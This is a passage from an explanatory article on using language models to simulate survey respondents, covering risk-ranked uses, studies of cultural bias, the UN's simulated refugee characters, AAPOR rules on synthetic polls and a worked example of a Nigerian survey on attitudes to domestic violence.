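| Fine-tuning on human answers | Large sets of human data and computing | Scarcity and post-training | Distributions of answers | Can narrow the spread; weaker on unfamiliar tasks |
| Regional text | Local writing and a new or retrained model | Scarcity and content | Limited results so far | International text may still dominate |
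| Feedback from more countries | Raters and new post-training | Post-training | Effect on simulations unknown | Raters may reward good manners over realism |
| Correction with real answers | About 100 randomly chosen people per population | Any, but only in the estimate | Removes most bias from averages | Small gain over interviews alone; simulated people unchanged |

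## Deciding what a simulation may be used for

None of these remedies makes a simulation reliable for every purpose, so whether to use a simulation depends on what happens if it is wrong. If a research team uses simulated people to find confusing questions, little is lost when the simulated people misread one. A ministry that bases policy on simulated opinions could harm millions of people who don't hold them.

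### Five uses and the cost of an error

| Use | Cost of an error | What could expose the error | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a questionnaire | A missed fault, or time spent on a false alarm | A test with real people | The simulation finds faults that researchers planted |
| Forming hypotheses | A failed study, or a good idea that nobody tests | The later study, but only for ideas it tests | Its predictions beat the researchers' own guesses |
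| Filling gaps in a survey | Biased figures among sound ones | Usually nothing | It recovers answers that researchers hid from it, better than standard statistics do |
| Estimating opinion | Policy or money aimed at the wrong people | A real survey | New human data on the same population and topic, with errors too small to change the decision |
| Speaking for people in decisions about them | People live with a decision they had no part in | Their objections, perhaps too late | Accuracy is not enough; they must agree to it and be able to overrule it |

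A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading US association of survey researchers, ranks the uses in much the same way in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). It considers pretesting the least risky use of simulated respondents, filling in missing answers more consequential, and replacing people altogether the most dangerous. The task force also suspects that models are least accurate for the populations that cost the most to interview, which is where simulation would save the most money.

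### The case for simulation and the case against it

Anthis and seven co-authors defend simulation in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They point out that research with people is expensive, many people decline to take part, and representative samples are hard to get. They think the weaknesses of simulations can be solved, and they recommend using simulations now for pilots and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false leads. They expect that, if accuracy improves, simulations will help replicate studies and eventually serve as complete studies, for example when researchers in low-income countries can't afford participants.

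Some of the best evidence offered for simulating people comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. The model's result is impressive, but the result for ordinary people means that common sense was enough to predict most of the effects. Anthis and his co-authors note that Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well the model did on the results that people found hard to predict, which are the ones most worth testing by experiment. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says findings of this kind are striking but are not evidence of a reliable way to avoid research with people.

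In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri fear that simulated participants will narrow the range of people science studies. They argued more broadly in 2024, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, that AI tools promise to overcome human shortcomings but can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. Scientists may then fail to notice that a few methods and viewpoints have crowded out the rest. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) adds that companies change their models without warning, and that researchers who depend on these tools start to choose questions the tools can handle. Crockett recommends open models built for specific tasks and continued funding for ethnography and other qualitative work.

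The criticism is weaker when researchers use simulation to test questionnaires, as long as people from the population then test the revised version. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* points out that high costs and recruitment problems already keep many populations out of research. If the savings from simulation pay for more interviews, it could even widen the range of people researchers study.

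Exploration is riskier than its defenders suggest, because dominant-culture skew can hide real patterns as well as suggest false ones. If every simulated Nigerian rejects wife-beating, a researcher has no reason to ask which Nigerians accept it. A false lead wastes one study, but a missed lead goes unnoticed because nobody runs the study that would reveal it. Researchers can reduce this risk by also collecting hypotheses from people who know the society, and by never dropping an idea just because a simulation showed no effect.

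The critics currently have the better argument about using simulations to estimate opinion outside well-studied countries. Even when nobody can afford a new survey, a simulation is rarely the only source of a rough estimate. Older surveys and data from neighbouring countries are often available, and in Wang's European comparison the neighbours' averages were closer to the truth than the model's estimates. A simulated figure can also make a real survey seem unnecessary.

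### Policy for people who do not exist

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) tested simulated opinion on the kind of questions governments ask. Dario Krpan of the London School of Economics and researchers at Strategy&, a consultancy owned by PwC, surveyed people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the participants' characteristics, including demographics and attitudes, and had it answer the same survey.

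On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries, but correlations tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states. The simulated people were also more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones, especially in the United States. Strategy&'s summary, *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, reports that GPT was more likely to overestimate support for policy proposals among Americans and to underestimate it among Saudis and Emiratis.

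These errors could lead a government to abandon a proposal that its citizens would have supported, or to cut financial education because the simulated citizens already understood interest rates. It also could not safely use the simulation to choose between campaigns, because the interventions in the study had different effects on real and simulated participants. Strategy& concludes that GPT could help gauge public reaction to a proposal but that using it in later stages of policymaking is "premature". Its caution is more convincing because a consultancy would presumably profit from a cheap replacement for fieldwork. Even the similar averages depended on real people, since the researchers built the simulated participants from the characteristics of those they had recruited.

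A simulation can match the average of real answers while its personas give stereotyped ones, so two commercial comparisons that seem to disagree can both be right. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a British test in which simulated answers had "central tendencies similar to real respondents". Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating 996 individuals from their demographics roughly tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall distribution. Prolific's business is recruiting human participants, so it has an interest in this result.

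Biased simulated answers can appear to support a prejudice with data. Someone who already believed that Moroccans or Nigerians care less about morality could cite numbers from models that underestimate these groups' moral concern. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail advises social scientists not to replace participants with models.

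Funders may also decide that they no longer need to pay for fieldwork. This is a worry about the future rather than a documented effect. Survey-based personas, fine-tuning, statistical correction and accuracy checks all need answers from real people, so replacing a national survey with a simulation would make later simulations of that country less accurate and harder to check.

### Simulated refugees and synthetic polls

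In May 2025, the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research presented two AI characters: Amina, a refugee from Sudan in Chad's Metche camp, and Abdalla, a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, explains that the characters answered using cultural information that AI programs called "anthropologist agents" had gathered and organized. He suggests that such characters could speed up needs assessments, overcome language barriers and simulate conversations with hard-to-reach people.

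404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* reports that when a reporter asked Amina how she was, she replied, "It's tough here in the camp, but we're staying strong." The answer is plausible, but someone who had never been to Chad could have written it. An aid agency that used it in a needs assessment would learn how the collected documents describe refugees, even though the answer is worded as if a refugee were speaking.

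The characters were demonstrations, and there is no sign that any agency used them to allocate aid. SCTY (2025), which describes the workshop, calls such demos "provocations" meant to cause useful discomfort. Abdalla was proposed as a way for negotiators to practise, which is easier to defend. A poor imitation could teach them bad habits, but it would not take a commander's place in the talks. The problem with Amina is that she speaks for people who did not choose her and cannot correct her.

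Albrecht argues that affected communities must help govern the characters, with authority to approve or change what they say. This is the right condition, but it removes much of the reason for having the characters, because an agency that can reach refugees to approve Amina's answers can usually ask them its questions directly.

Consent matters for ordinary survey participants too. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance for the market research industry, warns that building simulated respondents from people's answers may differ materially from the purpose for which people gave those answers. Someone who agreed to one interview about shopping may not want a digital copy of themselves answering questions about religion for years. Consent forms should therefore mention this use.

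Simulated opinion has already been presented to the public as polling. 50+1 (2026), which collects and averages polls, explains why it excludes "polls" such as those by the company Aaru, whose respondents are AI agents. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, states that AI-generated respondents are not participants. Under the code, researchers should not call data created with AI a "poll" or "survey". If they mix simulated and human answers, they must disclose this, describe how they generated the simulated answers and give the number of human ones.

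Rothschild and colleagues don't require or recommend that studies report how many instances of a model they ran, because that figure is often ambiguous and reveals little about the quality of the data. They include the number of simulated answers, 500, in their sample wording, but add that nobody can calculate a margin of error from them. Without that warning, readers could find answers from ten thousand simulated Nigerians more convincing than answers from a thousand real ones. However, the code binds only AAPOR's members, and invented figures spread easily. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organization that had made up polls as a "social experiment", after at least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a political candidate had shared them.

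### Describing views without endorsing them

An accurate simulation of Kenyans would sometimes answer that it is acceptable for a man to beat his wife. Correcting dominant-culture bias could therefore make models repeat discriminatory views. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tried to test this objection by having five models answer World Values Survey questions. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters.

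The second column of the table shows the rank correlation between whether a country is Western and how closely the model's answers match those of people in that country. The other columns give the percentage of answers that the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
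| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This is true when they are compared with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, which had the strongest Western lean, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen, and under all three regional charters it had more violations than BLOOM, the least Western model. The main pattern is that GPT-4 did well, perhaps because of its post-training, and five models are too few to separate the effect of post-training from that of culture.

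The judging adds uncertainty. When the researchers checked 150 verdicts by hand, about 9% were wrong, which is a lot when models differ by only a few percentage points. The judges also counted some factual claims, not just opinions, as violations. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, which is true in some countries, but the judges marked this as a violation of political rights.

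More importantly, the prompt named no population and ended with "my answer would be", so the study measured the models' default answers. If an assistant tells a user that a man who can't father children "is not a real man", as Llama-3 and BLOOM did, the user may reasonably take this as the assistant's view. The same answer from a simulated Zimbabwean is a claim about what some Zimbabweans think, and should be judged by whether they do think it.

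*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* makes a similar distinction. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of the English has to include the mistake, even if removing it would make the simulation politer. In Tajikistan, for example, only 23% of World Values Survey respondents said that wife-beating is never justified, compared with 91% in New Zealand. A charity that wants to change attitudes to wife-beating in Tajikistan needs to know what those attitudes are.

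A simulated answer meant as a description must still be accurate. If a simulation exaggerates how many Kenyans condone violence, it unfairly attributes that view to Kenyans who do not hold it. Researchers can separate description from endorsement by asking the model what share of a population would give each answer, instead of publishing first-person statements that others may quote without the context. They should also run simulations separately from any assistant that gives advice. The assistant can then reject wife-beating for every user while a research model estimates how many people accept it.

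### A survey of Nigerian adults

Suppose a charity wants to run campaigns against domestic violence in Nigeria, which has six geopolitical zones. It will fund campaigns in every zone where at least 30% of adults think a man is ever justified in beating his wife. It can afford about 2,000 interviews, and a company offers it 10,000 simulated Nigerians for much less.

The charity can safely let a model test the questionnaire. It plants ten faults, such as a question that asks about hitting and shouting at once, and counts how many the model finds in each fieldwork language. The model does not need to be very accurate. If checking a reported fault takes ten minutes, and a fault that reaches the field wastes an eight-hour day, testing saves time when more than one in 48 reported faults is real. People still have to try the questionnaire afterwards, since a model's fluent answer in Hausa doesn't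 show that Hausa speakers understand the question.

The charity might also use the simulation to estimate how much Nigerians' answers vary, so it can decide how many people to interview. A reasonable minimum for spread retention is 0.9. At that level, the charity would recruit 81% of the people it needs, and its margin of error would be 11% wider than planned, which it could tolerate. At the 0.11 that Ziaei measured in Nigeria, it would recruit only about 1% of the people it needs, so it should use the spread from an earlier survey instead.

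The main question is whether simulated Nigerians could replace the interviews. The charity expects some zones to be near its 30% limit and decides that it can accept an error of five percentage points. To check whether the model is that accurate, it needs real answers from each zone. For a share p and a margin of error m, a simple random sample has to include

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

people. With p = 0.30 and m = 0.05, this is 323 people per zone, or 1,938 in all. Interviewing people in clusters, as most national surveys do, would require more. The interviews needed to check the simulation would thus use up the budget, and they would already answer the charity's question.

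Tests on other questions in Nigeria may not show how accurate the company's model is on family violence, because accuracy often doesn't carry over from one topic to another. GPT-5, for example, distinguished societies' norms about kissing far better than their norms about talking. The charity should interview people unless the company can show that its model makes only small errors on new, unpublished questions about family violence in every zone, and that it is more accurate than the latest published survey, which is free.

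The charity could still combine the simulated answers with the interviews through rectification. If preparing and checking the simulation costs 10% as much as the interviews, it has to add at least 10% to their precision. This requires a correlation of about 0.30 between the real and simulated answers of the same people. The models in Suchecki and Florès's European study reached 0.26 and 0.28, so the charity would probably do better to spend the money on more interviews.

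Some people will refuse to answer such a sensitive question. The charity could hide some of the answers it has and test whether the model recovers them, but this would not show that the model is right about people who refuse, who may differ from those who answer. It is safer to calculate the lowest and highest values the true share could take. If 8% refuse in a zone and 34% of the others accept wife-beating, the true share in the sample is between 31.3%, if none of those who refused accept it, and 39.3%, if all of them do. The charity should fund the zone either way. If 31% of the others accept it, the range is 28.5% to 36.5%, so the charity should try again to interview those who refused, perhaps with a more private way to answer.

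Finally, the charity must decide what the campaigns should offer, such as shelters or legal advice. Simulating Nigerian women might help it find options it had overlooked, but it should not use the simulation to choose which to offer. Real women in the zones will live with the result and know things that no questionnaire covers, such as whom they would trust with a complaint.

The charity's report could include a statement like this:

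> We interviewed 1,938 adults in Nigeria's six zones. Before the interviews, we had a language model answer the draft questionnaire to help us find faulty questions. Two researchers reviewed every change, and 60 people tested the revised version. All results come from human respondents.

Rothschild and colleagues generally don't require disclosure when AI only helps to write or edit a questionnaire, but a one-sentence disclosure is easy to add and prevents suspicion. An appendix should give the model's name and version, the dates of use, the settings and the prompts. The charity could also record the model's estimate for each zone before the interviews begin and publish it next to the real figure, so that the next team that considers simulating Nigerians has a fair test to consult.
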